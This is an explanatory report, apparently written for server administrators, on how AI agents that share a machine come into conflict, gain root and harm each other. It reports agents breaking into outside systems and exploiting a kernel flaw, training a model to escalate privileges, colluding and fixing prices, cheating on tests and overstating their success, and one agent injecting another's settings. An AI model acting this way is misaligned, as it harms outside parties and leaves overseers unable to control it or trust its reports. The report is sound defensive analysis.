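Developers can train models to stop at legitimate obstacles. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such exercises and one without. It released the version without them because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and its staff found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it went back to a midpoint in the training and continued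 with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how badly a model explained away reasons to stop, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1.

### Telling agents about each other and naming an owner

A company that rents a model can't retrain it, but it decides what its agents know when they start. The administrator of the example server could put this in every agent's instructions:

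> Three agents have accounts on this server, each working for a different employee. The shop belongs to the operations manager. Do not stop, replace or restrict anything that another account has started. If your task conflicts with another agent's, leave the shop as it is, write to the operations manager, and wait.

In *ClashBench*, a milder reminder that the machine was shared reduced takeovers only slightly. An experiment in Anthropic's incident assessment suggests that a plain statement about permission may work better. During one exercise, Opus 4.7 failed to break into a fictional company's chat application, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that instead. The researchers later restarted the model from points in that run's record, with altered evidence, and measured how often it acted against the real site.

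| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | about 67% |
| A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | about 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note in the user's message prohibiting access | 0% |

The registration record made no real difference because the model already correctly treated the company as real. The model wrongly assumed it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of the re-runs. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it always answered that nobody had. An administrator should therefore expect an agent to assume it is allowed to stop u3's program unless the instructions forbid it.

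The researchers' hints that the systems were real had less effect on Mythos 5, which mostly continued its own attack. According to SC Media, it never continued once they told it directly and unambiguously that the systems were real.

Naming an owner gives the agents somebody to ask, but the owner must be able to choose between the employees' orders. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, assigning roles to the agents or appointing one of them "CEO" made little difference. The newer models in that experiment avoided conflict by keeping to their own files, but the migration agents can't do this because the shop can have only one backend. A lead agent could organize their work, but if it chose Go over Rust, it would overrule one of the employees.

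The operations manager can settle some cases in advance. For example, a rule could require each agent to record its claim in a shared file before it touches the live shop, and to stop and report if it finds an earlier claim. The claim should expire after a few hours, in case the agent that made it crashes. If the manager doesn't answer the report, the old Python backend keeps running, so customers lose nothing while the agents wait. An agent with root access can still delete the claim, so the rule only works if the agents respect it.

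### A working way to stop

Telling an agent to stop doesn't help if the harness won't let it. In January 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 4.6 an exercise in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model accidentally gave the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

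The model also looked for other permitted ways to reach the target, and found none. It then discovered that it could reach the internet, which its instructions had said was impossible, and got into an unrelated organisation's machine. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model reached its token limit. Anthropic found the incident in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that tests AI models and is now investigating all four cases.

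If the abort command had worked, the run would probably have ended before the break-in, which is partly why Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three. But the model didn't have to attack anyone just because it couldn't leave. In its recorded reasoning, it never questioned whether it had permission, and it considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in only about 1% of passages. Justin Cappos, a security professor, described the model to CBS News as "fundamentally confused about what is happening" (*Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*). The incident happened in a single run of an unfinished model, and Anthropic's analysis is preliminary.

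Two controlled experiments, both using programming tasks, measure the effect of giving agents a working way out of a conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tasks' automatic tests to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could instead submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. All three models are now old.

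In the newer study, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine problems with faulty tests. She counted a run as cheating if the agent hardcoded an answer or altered the tests. She compared a written policy against cheating with a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority.

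| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in its instructions | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

Each row covers 360 runs. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The two exceptions were Google's Gemini models, one of which cheated more than usual with only the tool or only the policy. A company should therefore test such measures on the model it uses.

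The results support giving agents a rule and an exit together, but each of Gomez's agents worked alone. On a shared server, if the Go agent reports the conflict and waits while the Rust agent carries on, the Rust agent wins by ignoring the rule. To prevent this, the exit on the example server should suspend changes to the shop for all three agents until the manager decides. Anthropic also had an abort command, so the administrator should test the exit beforehand rather than assume that providing one is enough.

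### Agents that cooperate too well

Agents that think about each other may settle a conflict, but they may also help each other do something forbidden. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, ran publicly available models through simplified reconstructions of the four main steps of the Hugging Face attack, usually 64 times per step. In one step, the agent had an impossible hacking task and could find a message board where the researchers' program had posted notes that appeared to come from other agents that wanted internet access.

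GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, reasoned about the other agents in 2% of runs, even after it had seen obvious signs of them. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% of runs, and then often posted a way to break out for the others to use. A company that updates its model by a single version may therefore find that its agents treat each other quite differently.

In another step, an agent lacked a file it needed and could ask other agents for it. Few asked, but many more did when the researchers added a line telling the agent it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. Slocum and colleagues expect collusion to become more common as developers train agents to work in groups. The rates are not estimates for real servers, because the agents often suspected a test and the researchers don't know how closely the planted notes resembled the real ones.

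Anthropic's agents also colluded in a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Customers benefit from price wars, so the agents avoided conflict at the customers' expense.

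On the shared server, a helpful u1 might add a sudo rule for u2 so that u2 can finish its task. Nobody would be locked out and no agent would complain, but u2 would have root without the administrator's consent.

Training can make agents too aggressive or too deferential towards other agents. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the simulated businesses of Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent made them too ready to defer to other agents.

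The safest instruction an operator can give is probably a narrow one. The agents may ask each other what their orders are, on a channel the administrator can read, but they must report any conflict to the operations manager. They may not trade access rights or settle the conflict themselves.

### How reliable good behaviour is

The best result for conduct alone is Mythos 5's 98% truce rate in 120 episodes. Two episodes therefore had no truce, or three if Anthropic rounded up from 97.5%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval for the true failure rate of 0.2% to 5.9% with two failures and 0.5% to 7.1% with three. This method gives a slightly wider range than the approximation used for the 94% to 99.5% range quoted earlier for truces.

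A small failure rate matters more when conflicts recur. If p is the chance that one conflict ends without a truce, the chance of at least one such failure in n independent conflicts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the company's agents have one conflict a week. With two failures in 120, p is about 1.7%, so the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 58%. At the ends of the interval for p, that chance is about 10% and 96%. Even the best-behaved model in the test might fail at least once a year at most companies or at only a few.

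The calculation also counts a truce as a success even if one agent first locked out the others. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened with Mythos 5. If a quarter of its truces began that way, about 30 of the 120 episodes would have included a lockout, and the failure rate for anyone who needs uninterrupted access would be around 25% instead of 2%.

Asking agents what they would do is a poor way for a company to measure how often they misbehave in a conflict. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, yet it cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks. Across the five models compared, answers were only weakly related to actions. When agents cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of cases, so a company can't rely on their reports either.

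*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answer depended on the form of the question. When the model had to choose between two options, it gave less than a 0.1% probability to sending restricted data to an unauthorised outsider. When it could answer in its own words or use a tool, it chose to send the data in all ten samples of each kind. So the administrator would learn more by copying the server, creating the three accounts and giving the agents contradictory orders than by asking them whether they would lock out a colleague.

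### Conduct and enforced limits

Many security specialists conclude that an agent's conduct shouldn't count as a safeguard at all. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode told SC Media that organisations should "stop treating the model itself as the primary security boundary" and rely on measures such as least privilege, separated networks and human approval. The reliability figures support him on the primary boundary, since a file permission that the kernel enforced only 98% of the time would be unacceptable.

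But limits also fail, and the outcome then depends on the agent. All four of Anthropic's incidents began with a mistake that left an exercise connected to the internet. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them, but it still argues that Claude should behave well when other protections fail.

Agents also respond differently when a limit blocks them. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with the Claude Code filter that refuses dangerous actions. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. Anthropic ran only a few of these replays, but they suggest that some agents test limits much more than others.

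The two kinds of protection can be combined in one estimate:

chance of a lockout = chance that an agent attempts one × chance that the limits fail when it does

In an invented example, if agents attempted a lockout in one conflict out of four and the limits failed in one attempt out of a hundred, a lockout would succeed in one conflict out of 400. Halving either rate would halve the result. But an agent determined to win would attempt lockouts more often and also search for gaps in the limits, so both rates would rise together.

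For a repair agent with full root, the second number is 1, because nothing on the server stops it from locking an account. The other agents are protected only by how it behaves until somebody withdraws its rights. For an agent like u3, which has no sudo rule, the second number depends on whether it can find a way to get root.

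## Whether agents can get root that nobody gave them

Deleting u1's sudo rule removes the easiest way for u1's agent to lock out u2 and u3, but it protects them only if the agent cannot become root through a mistake in the server's setup or a flaw in its software. Agents have become root in both ways. In most measurements, researchers had told the agent to become root, so the results show what agents can do when they try. There are fewer cases in which nobody asked for root, and no rates are available from them, but they are closer to what happens on the company's server, where each agent's only task is to rewrite a backend.

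### Servers with a planted mistake

Most of the figures come from a benchmark in *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) that tests whether language models can do part of the job of a penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission and reports the weaknesses. It has 12 Linux systems, each with one planted mistake from one of five classes. The agent logs in to an ordinary account and is told to become root.

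| Class | Systems | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo rules and programs that run as root | 3 | The account may run every command as root, or one program that can start others |
| Passwords | 3 | Root's password is easy to guess, matches the account's own, or sits in a text file |
| Leaked secrets | 3 | A settings file or command history contains root's password, or a login key opens root's account |
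| Group membership | 1 | The account belongs to the `docker` group |
| Scheduled jobs | 2 | Root regularly runs a script that the account can edit, or a backup command that the account can influence |

The example server has had mistakes from three of these classes: u2's sudo rule for vim, u2's membership in the `docker` group, and the backup script that root ran but the shop account owned.

In the original tests, GPT-4-Turbo became root on 33% of the systems without help. A hint about where to look raised this to 66%, as did a routine that made the model review what it had learned. With both, it reached 83%. For comparison, one professional with seven years' experience spent about five minutes on each system and solved roughly 75%. Conventional automatic tools solved between 8% and 25%. They work from fixed rules, as Happe and colleagues point out, so they can list the files on a server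 but, unlike a language model, cannot read a stored email and recognise a password in it.

Small models did much worse. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) investigated why in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, using models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each solved one of 12 systems, or 8%. They wrote long commands that didn't work, repeated themselves, and overlooked useful information in the output of earlier commands. The researchers gave them a library of hacking guides, a checklist of places to look, and a step in which the model analysed each result before continuing. With these aids and a one-line hint for each system, both models reached 67%, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 83%. Without the hints, the aids helped the small models only a little, because those models had more trouble finding a system's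 weakness than exploiting it.

These percentages overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, since a system counted as solved if any one of three attempts succeeded. If all 12 systems were equally hard, a model with a 31% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to score 67%. The researchers had to replace Llama 3.1 8B with a modified version because the original sometimes refused the task. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can make the same replacement.

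Normann and colleagues gave each model ten attempts on each of the same 12 systems and counted all 120. The model had to become root within 20 rounds. A round is one reply from the model, together with the commands it contains. To prove success, the agent had to read a random secret from a file that only root could open.

| Model | Attempts that reached root within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, without special training | 40.8% |
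| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, after learning from examples | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, after further practice | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

DeepSeek V3.2 was slow more than incapable, and reached 92.5% when it had 60 rounds.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, the smallest model in the table, in two stages. It first learned from 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash on practice servers. These had similar mistakes to the benchmark's but different passwords, file names and vulnerable programs. It then practised by itself, with this reward for each attempt:

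R = (2s − 1) + 0.1·s·q − 0.05·e

Here s is 1 if the agent became root and 0 if it did not, q runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for quicker successes, and e is 1 if the agent sent a malformed instruction to its harness. Every success therefore earns at least 0.95, and no failure earns more than −1. The formula has no term for damage the agent does to the server. Training cost about $121, after which each successful escalation cost about 0.2 cents, compared with roughly 18 cents with Claude Opus 4.7.

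The trained model failed only on the `docker` system, a class the researchers had deliberately left out of its training. It succeeded there in two of ten attempts. In the other eight, it noticed the group membership and usually became root inside a container, but could not get from there to the host. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten attempts without special training, so larger models evidently know this route already.

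Every system in the benchmark has a mistake to find, so the 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't mean that it can become root on any Linux server. None of these studies tested agents on a server without mistakes, where an agent might give up, report a weakness that doesn't exist, or break something while searching. The three studies also share authors and the same 12 systems, so they are not independent. But the mistakes are ordinary, and two professional testers judged the selection representative. An administrator should assume that any such mistake on the server gives root to a capable agent that looks for it. Deleting u1's sudo rule, for example, does little if u1 is also in the `docker` group, because membership in that group also gives root.

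### Root as a way round an obstacle

Agents have also obtained root when their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The best-documented example is the training run, mentioned earlier, in which an OpenAI agent used its browser's root rights to rewrite the sudo rules. Its task was to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular last-updated time. The site had no function for setting that time, so the agent made itself root and altered the running program to change it.

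The training software gave the agent a positive reward because the post now showed the right time. OpenAI acknowledges that such rewards can make a model more likely to repeat the behavior, and it found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that later attacked Hugging Face. Normann and colleagues deliberately rewarded their model for becoming root, whereas OpenAI did so by accident, because it rewarded the result without checking how the agent had reached it. The account is credible because OpenAI had the full records and the story reflects badly on the company. However, the setting was artificial, and the browser should never have run as root.

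Another case, from March 2026, is harder to weigh. The security company Irregular ran agents in a simulated company, and one of them found administrator credentials. These were like the leaked secrets in the benchmark, but the agent's job was to handle backups. Because the company was simulated, the case doesn't show how often agents find such credentials in real companies.

The other case concerns a Codex agent that reportedly used its membership of the `docker` group in place of sudo. This is a single report about one agent, so it doesn't show how often this happens. There is little reason to doubt that it could happen, though, since two of the models in the table above became root through the group in every attempt. A person might also not see it as breaking a rule. If an administrator withholds sudo but leaves an account in the group, the permissions conflict on whether the agent may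 act as root, and an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to follow the one that allows it.

At least in the social media and Codex cases, these agents needed a way past something that kept them from finishing a task. OpenAI's figures from the hacking test ExploitGym fit this pattern. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer. Those without a solution kept looking until they found something they were not supposed to use.

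This matters to an administrator who is about to remove sudo. If u1's orders still require it to replace the running shop but it no longer has a permitted way to do so, the administrator has given it an impossible task. It is safer to change the orders at the same time, or to add the broker and the reporting tool described earlier.

Ordinary deployed agents are probably less inclined to go this far than OpenAI's were. When the company reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that Codex customers get, agents compromised systems outside the test at less than 1% of the earlier rate. These are preliminary results from OpenAI about its own product, but they suggest that the rates in its research environment would greatly overstate the danger on a web shop's server.

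### The escalations of July 2026

Even a server set up without mistakes runs software with flaws in it. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own machines with an exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. The flaw was in the Linux kernel's networking code, and it let someone with an ordinary account inside a container become root on the host. A researcher had published exploit code for it on 4 July, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, a notice for the university's administrators.

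Agents had already got control of a container that ran Artifactory, OpenAI's package server. They recognised that the kernel of the machine underneath was a version with the flaw, downloaded the published exploit, adapted it to that machine and became root. The machine was one of the computers, or nodes, in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, which distributes containers across them. The agents then became administrators of the cluster. They also started a container with access to a copy of a node's disk, after an earlier attempt failed.

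About an hour after becoming root, agents replaced the programs that accepted connections to one of the test's targets. This gave them control of a service that other agents were using. At 17:34, three minutes before OpenAI's staff began stopping the test, agents also solved a task in the way the test intended.

Unlike the agent with the social media post, these agents had been told to hack. But they were told to attack a target inside the test, not to take over the machine running it. The case therefore falls between the benchmarks and the accidental escalations. It shows that agents will use a kernel flaw that their task doesn't call for, though these agents did so in a setting full of hacking tasks, with the usual safeguards switched off.

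It isn't clear whether prompt patching would have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the exploit, which had been published 15 days earlier. By 23 July, patches were available for most affected versions of Linux, according to a UW–Madison notice to its administrators, but neither the university nor OpenAI states whether one existed for OpenAI's nodes on the 19th. The notice offered a temporary workaround, a change to one kernel setting, for machines that couldn't be restarted immediately. It mentioned no reports of attackers using the flaw, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed that its agents had done so. After the disclosure, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*).

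At Hugging Face, agents became root by a different route. They first used flaws in the service that displays datasets to run commands on its servers, eventually on 41 of them. Each program in a Kubernetes cluster has an identity that determines what it may ask the cluster to do. On 11 July, an agent controlling one of the servers used such permissions to enter a container that already had extensive rights over its host node, and from there it became root on the node. OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw in this escalation. As in the chain from u3 through the shop account to root, every link in it was a permission that somebody had granted.

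From the same server, the agent read the stored credential of a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With it, the agent could see about 54 destinations and inspect one cluster with an administrator's view. Early on 12 July, agents started a container in another cluster with full access to the container's host. They had gone from running commands on one server to administrator and host access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

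Another agent, running GPT-5.6, used the same flaw on a different server but got no further. The temporary credentials it found let it read information about its own node, but Kubernetes denied its requests for a wider list and for stored secrets. The limits on those credentials worked, but agents got past them elsewhere because they could reach other credentials with wider rights from the same kind of server.

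In another incident, on 9 July, two agents working separately became root in the virtual machine that contained their test sandbox. OpenAI does not explain how. Agents also became root inside a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its platform and isolation were not compromised, so root in that container did not give the agents root on the host.

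### Flaws that nobody has published

An agent that can download an exploit needs only enough skill to adapt it. Finding a new flaw used to be much harder. Penetration testers interviewed by Happe and Cito said they would never look for unknown flaws when trying to become root, because they didn't have time. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found and used such flaws by itself on Linux and other systems. OpenAI has since measured the cost of doing so.

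In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a group of agents, based on an unreleased model, against the latest Linux kernel. The agents had to find flaws that give an ordinary user root, then write a working exploit and a patch for each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. Some agents selected the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Others searched these parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group triggered 1,724 of them in virtual machines. Finally, agents tried to turn the most promising ones into exploits against a normal desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. They produced 1,169 working exploits from 948 distinct flaws.

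The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 for each of the 948. According to OpenAI, the released model GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. In three months, the number rose more than fivefold and the cost of each fell by more than half, even though Linux developers had been strengthening the kernel.

Agents' claims of success need checking. In an early run, agents claimed 200 root exploits, but in 20 of them they had used an unknown flaw instead of the intended one. OpenAI then tightened its rules and added an independent check. Human researchers also review each exploit before OpenAI reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the total of 948.

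All these exploits start from an unprivileged account. As Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains, they don't by themselves let anybody into a machine from the internet. That limits how useful they are to outsiders, but not to u1, u2 and u3, which already have accounts on the company's server.

The average price is a poor guide to what one agent would have to spend on one server. It is the cost of the whole search divided by 948 results, and an agent needs only one. The search also used many agents working in stages, virtual machines for testing exploits, and a model not yet available to the public. A lone agent on the web shop's server would have to test its exploit on the live machine, where a failed attempt could crash the kernel and take the shop offline. None of the reported cases involves an ordinary agent that discovered a new kernel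 flaw to finish a routine task.

OpenAI nevertheless recommends assuming, for now, that an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches is equivalent to root for an attacker with resources. It also expects that within a few years, if a program contains flaws, "frontier models will likely be able to discover them", as quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that forecast because it sells models for finding and repairing such flaws, but the October run lends the forecast support.

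### What configuration and patching can close

Narrow sudo rules, a strong and unique root password, no stray keys, no unnecessary group memberships, and scripts that only root can change would close every route in the benchmark by removing its 12 planted mistakes. Careful configuration would also have closed the Hugging Face agents' path from a server program to root on its node, and the social media agent's path through its browser, since both depended on rights that those programs didn't need.

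This is the most valuable work for the company with the web shop. Where agents have become root outside hacking tests, they used rights and credentials they could already reach. They did not need a kernel flaw, and an agent trying to finish a migration will probably try the easy route first.

Prompt patching narrows the route through published flaws but can't close it. Some time always passes between the publication of an exploit and the moment when the administrator installs the patch and restarts the machine. If n published kernel exploits affect a server in a year, and each remains usable for d days, then

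days exposed per year ≤ n × d

The two sides are equal if the periods don't overlap. With ten such exploits a year, a 15-day delay could leave the server exposed for up to 150 days, and a two-day delay for up to 20. Ten is an invented number, but such flaws do arrive in clusters. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has three entries dated 18 and 19 May 2026, all with public exploit code, and attackers were already using one of them. Patches existed for all three, so a server that updated automatically would have been exposed only briefly.

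Patching can't protect a server from flaws that developers haven't yet fixed. Ten days after OpenAI's October run began, 61 of the 948 flaws had a patch in the main version of the kernel and 43 had one in preparation. People were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. If these groups don't overlap, 545 were still unknown to the public. Even a fully updated server had hundreds of flaws through which an ordinary account could become root. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale, in which each round of updates closed one set of flaws and an OpenAI model told to break out of a virtual machine found others.

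Agents can therefore still get root through unpublished flaws, and an administrator can make this harder but not rule it out. One way is to reduce the parts of the kernel that ordinary accounts can reach. OpenAI's agents also attacked a version of Linux with fewer such parts and produced 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. That is only about a quarter more per exploit than on the desktop system, but OpenAI spent far less on this attack, so the figures are not strictly comparable. An administrator can also isolate the agent so that root is less useful to it, which OpenAI also recommends.

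How much of this the company needs depends on what its agents do. For three agents that rewrite a web shop under ordinary instructions, an audit and automatic updates would remove the routes that such agents have been seen to take. An agent that tests software for security flaws should not share a kernel with the shop or the other agents, whatever its sudo rules allow. It has the skills, the tools and a reason to attack, and the July cases show that it may not stop at its assigned target.

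## What an agent can do to others without root

Even if the audit and the updates work and none of the company's three agents can become root, the agents can still do harm by running programs, writing files, using disk space and processor time, and exchanging messages. In most of the known cases, the kernel allowed the commands because they came from an account with permission to run them.

### Agents under one account

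OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work unattended for very long periods, that nearly stopped every program in its environment by mistake. After finding that many of its file searches were stuck and that every new command hung, the model ran `kill -9 -1`, which stops every process the account is allowed to stop. The command would have applied across the model's pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together, but it timed out before it took effect.

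Schmalbach, in *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, explains that the kernel exempts only the process that sends the signal and process 1, the first program to start on the system. All other processes end without a chance to save their work. If all three of the company's agents worked under u1, one such command would end the work of all three, whereas separate accounts would confine the damage to one agent's programs. Unlike the killing loops in the migration test, this command was meant as a repair, so agents that share an account can harm each other this way without any dispute.

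OpenAI lists the incident among those that its new monitoring system missed, and rates it low in severity. The rating may be fair for a command that never ran, but the company doesn't say what else was running in the pod. It also doesn't say how often its models choose such broad commands, so the incident shows only that one did.

Agents that share an account can also lock each other out without root. The list of SSH keys accepted for an account is normally a file in its home directory, which anyone logged in to that account can edit. If the three agents logged in as u1 with different keys, any one of them could delete the other two agents' keys.

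Agents in the same folder can also destroy each other's unfinished work. Git's `reset --hard` command returns the tracked files in a folder to their last committed version, erasing any changes another agent has made since. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky commands in place of the user. By default, the reviewer blocks such resets on the presumption that they would discard uncommitted changes. It also blocks changes to a shared cluster that would affect other users' jobs, but lets Claude delete jobs that it created in the same session. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

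Separate accounts give firmer protection because the kernel enforces them. Schmalbach also recommends that each agent see only its own processes, as in a container, and that a supervisor program restart stuck jobs on request, much like the broker described earlier. In another incident, the same OpenAI model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without good reason, began logging in to other pods. It got into pods belonging to the employee it was working for but failed to get into other employees' pods. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it would be expected if the model was using that employee's own access.

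Separate accounts don't protect a program that belongs to none of the agents. Since all three agents can edit the web shop's code, any of them can make the shop stop other programs running under the shop account, including a rival's new backend.

### Settings that another agent can change

A harness such as Claude Code has permission rules that determine which commands an agent may run without asking. Anthropic notes that the harness enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can't change them. But the rules are stored in ordinary files, and the kernel lets any program running under the same account edit them.

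Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a 2025 security blog post, showed how an attacker could use one coding agent to compromise another when a developer used both on the same project. Hidden instructions in something that GitHub Copilot read made it change Claude Code's settings. When the developer next started Claude Code, it loaded the new settings and ran code that the attacker had chosen. Claude Code could then have changed Copilot's settings. Some companies had already stopped their agents from changing their own settings without the user's approval, but this didn't protect the settings of other companies' agents. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, decided that the problem wasn't severe enough to fix immediately.

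The demonstration required an attacker, so it doesn't show that agents would do this by themselves. But an agent has widened another's rights unprompted. In one of the incidents that OpenAI's monitoring missed, an OpenAI model needed a command-line tool and started a second agent to reach it, using an option that turns off the sandbox and all approval requests. The model could have used the tool without that option. Claude Code's auto mode blocks such launches by default.

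Anthropic and OpenAI now protect some settings files inside a project. The table compares the lists of protected files in Anthropic's documentation and in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers its agent Codex.

| Files in the project folder | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own settings folder | Protected, with a few exceptions | Protected if the folder exists |
| Git's own folder, which can hold scripts that run automatically | Protected | Protected |
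| The settings folder of VS Code, where Copilot keeps many of its settings | Protected | Not listed |
| The other company's settings folder | Not listed | Not listed |
| Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` | Not listed | Not listed |

Claude Code would now need approval to change Copilot's settings, but neither product's list of protected folders would have stopped Claude Code and Codex from changing each other's settings. Codex's sandbox has the operating system make the protected folders read-only, so a script that the agent writes can't change them either. Claude Code instead asks the user or the reviewing model for approval, depending on the mode. Both products have a mode that removes this protection. Settings in the user's home directory are safer, because by default both agents need approval to change files outside the project.

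A container does not solve this problem if it shares the project folder with the host. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that agents in its sandboxes can change every file in the shared folder, including editor settings and the scripts Git runs automatically, and that the changes appear on the host immediately. It advises users to review the changes as they would a proposal from an untrusted contributor.

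On the example server, each agent should keep its settings in its private home directory and work on its own copy of the code. If agents have to share a folder, the administrator can make root the owner of the settings files there, but must protect the folder as well, because an account that can write to a folder can normally rename another account's file in it and put a new one in its place.

Even when settings are protected, an agent can still attack others through shared code. If u2 runs tests that u3 has edited, commands u3 added run with u2's permissions and can read u2's login key. An agent should therefore test another's changes in a container that holds no keys.

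### Disk space, processor time and queues

Agents can also make a server unusable through ordinary requests. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started background programs that checked 30 times a second whether the system would accept their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

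A simple model explains why agents would do this. Suppose a slot in the queue opens from time to time and goes to whoever asks next. If agent i asks rᵢ times a second, its chance of getting the slot is roughly

rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If three agents each request a slot once a second, each gets a third of the slots. If one of them starts asking 30 times a second, it gets 30 of every 32 slots, or about 94%. When the other two do the same, each is back to a third, but the system must answer 90 requests a second instead of three. If answering requests takes up capacity that the jobs need, all three agents end up worse off than before.

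Anthropic attributes the result to conformity, because copies of one AI model tend to choose the same tactic. That would make the problem worse, but the model above suggests that quite different agents could produce the same result. Anthropic gives figures for only this run, and doesn't say how many agents took part, how long it lasted or how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the 117 jobs could be a small fraction of its capacity or nearly all of it.

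Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. A quota doesn't depend on either. The queue can accept one request a second from each account and ignore the rest, or keep a waiting list so that asking again gains nothing. Linux can also limit each account's disk space, memory, processor time and number of processes.

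Quotas have gaps as well, because they count usage by account. If u1 makes the shop write enormous log files, those files count against the shop's quota, and the shop may run out of space and stop while u1 is still far below its own limit. Equal shares also don't reflect how important a job is, so an urgent repair may have to wait behind a routine test unless somebody decides which jobs come first.

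### Borrowed authority

An agent without the permissions it needs can sometimes get what it wants by asking another agent that has them, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. People can exploit this too, and the best evidence comes from a study in which people made most of the requests.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command, in some cases with sudo. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Most had no authority over the agents, so the agents should have checked with their owners before carrying out any significant request from them.

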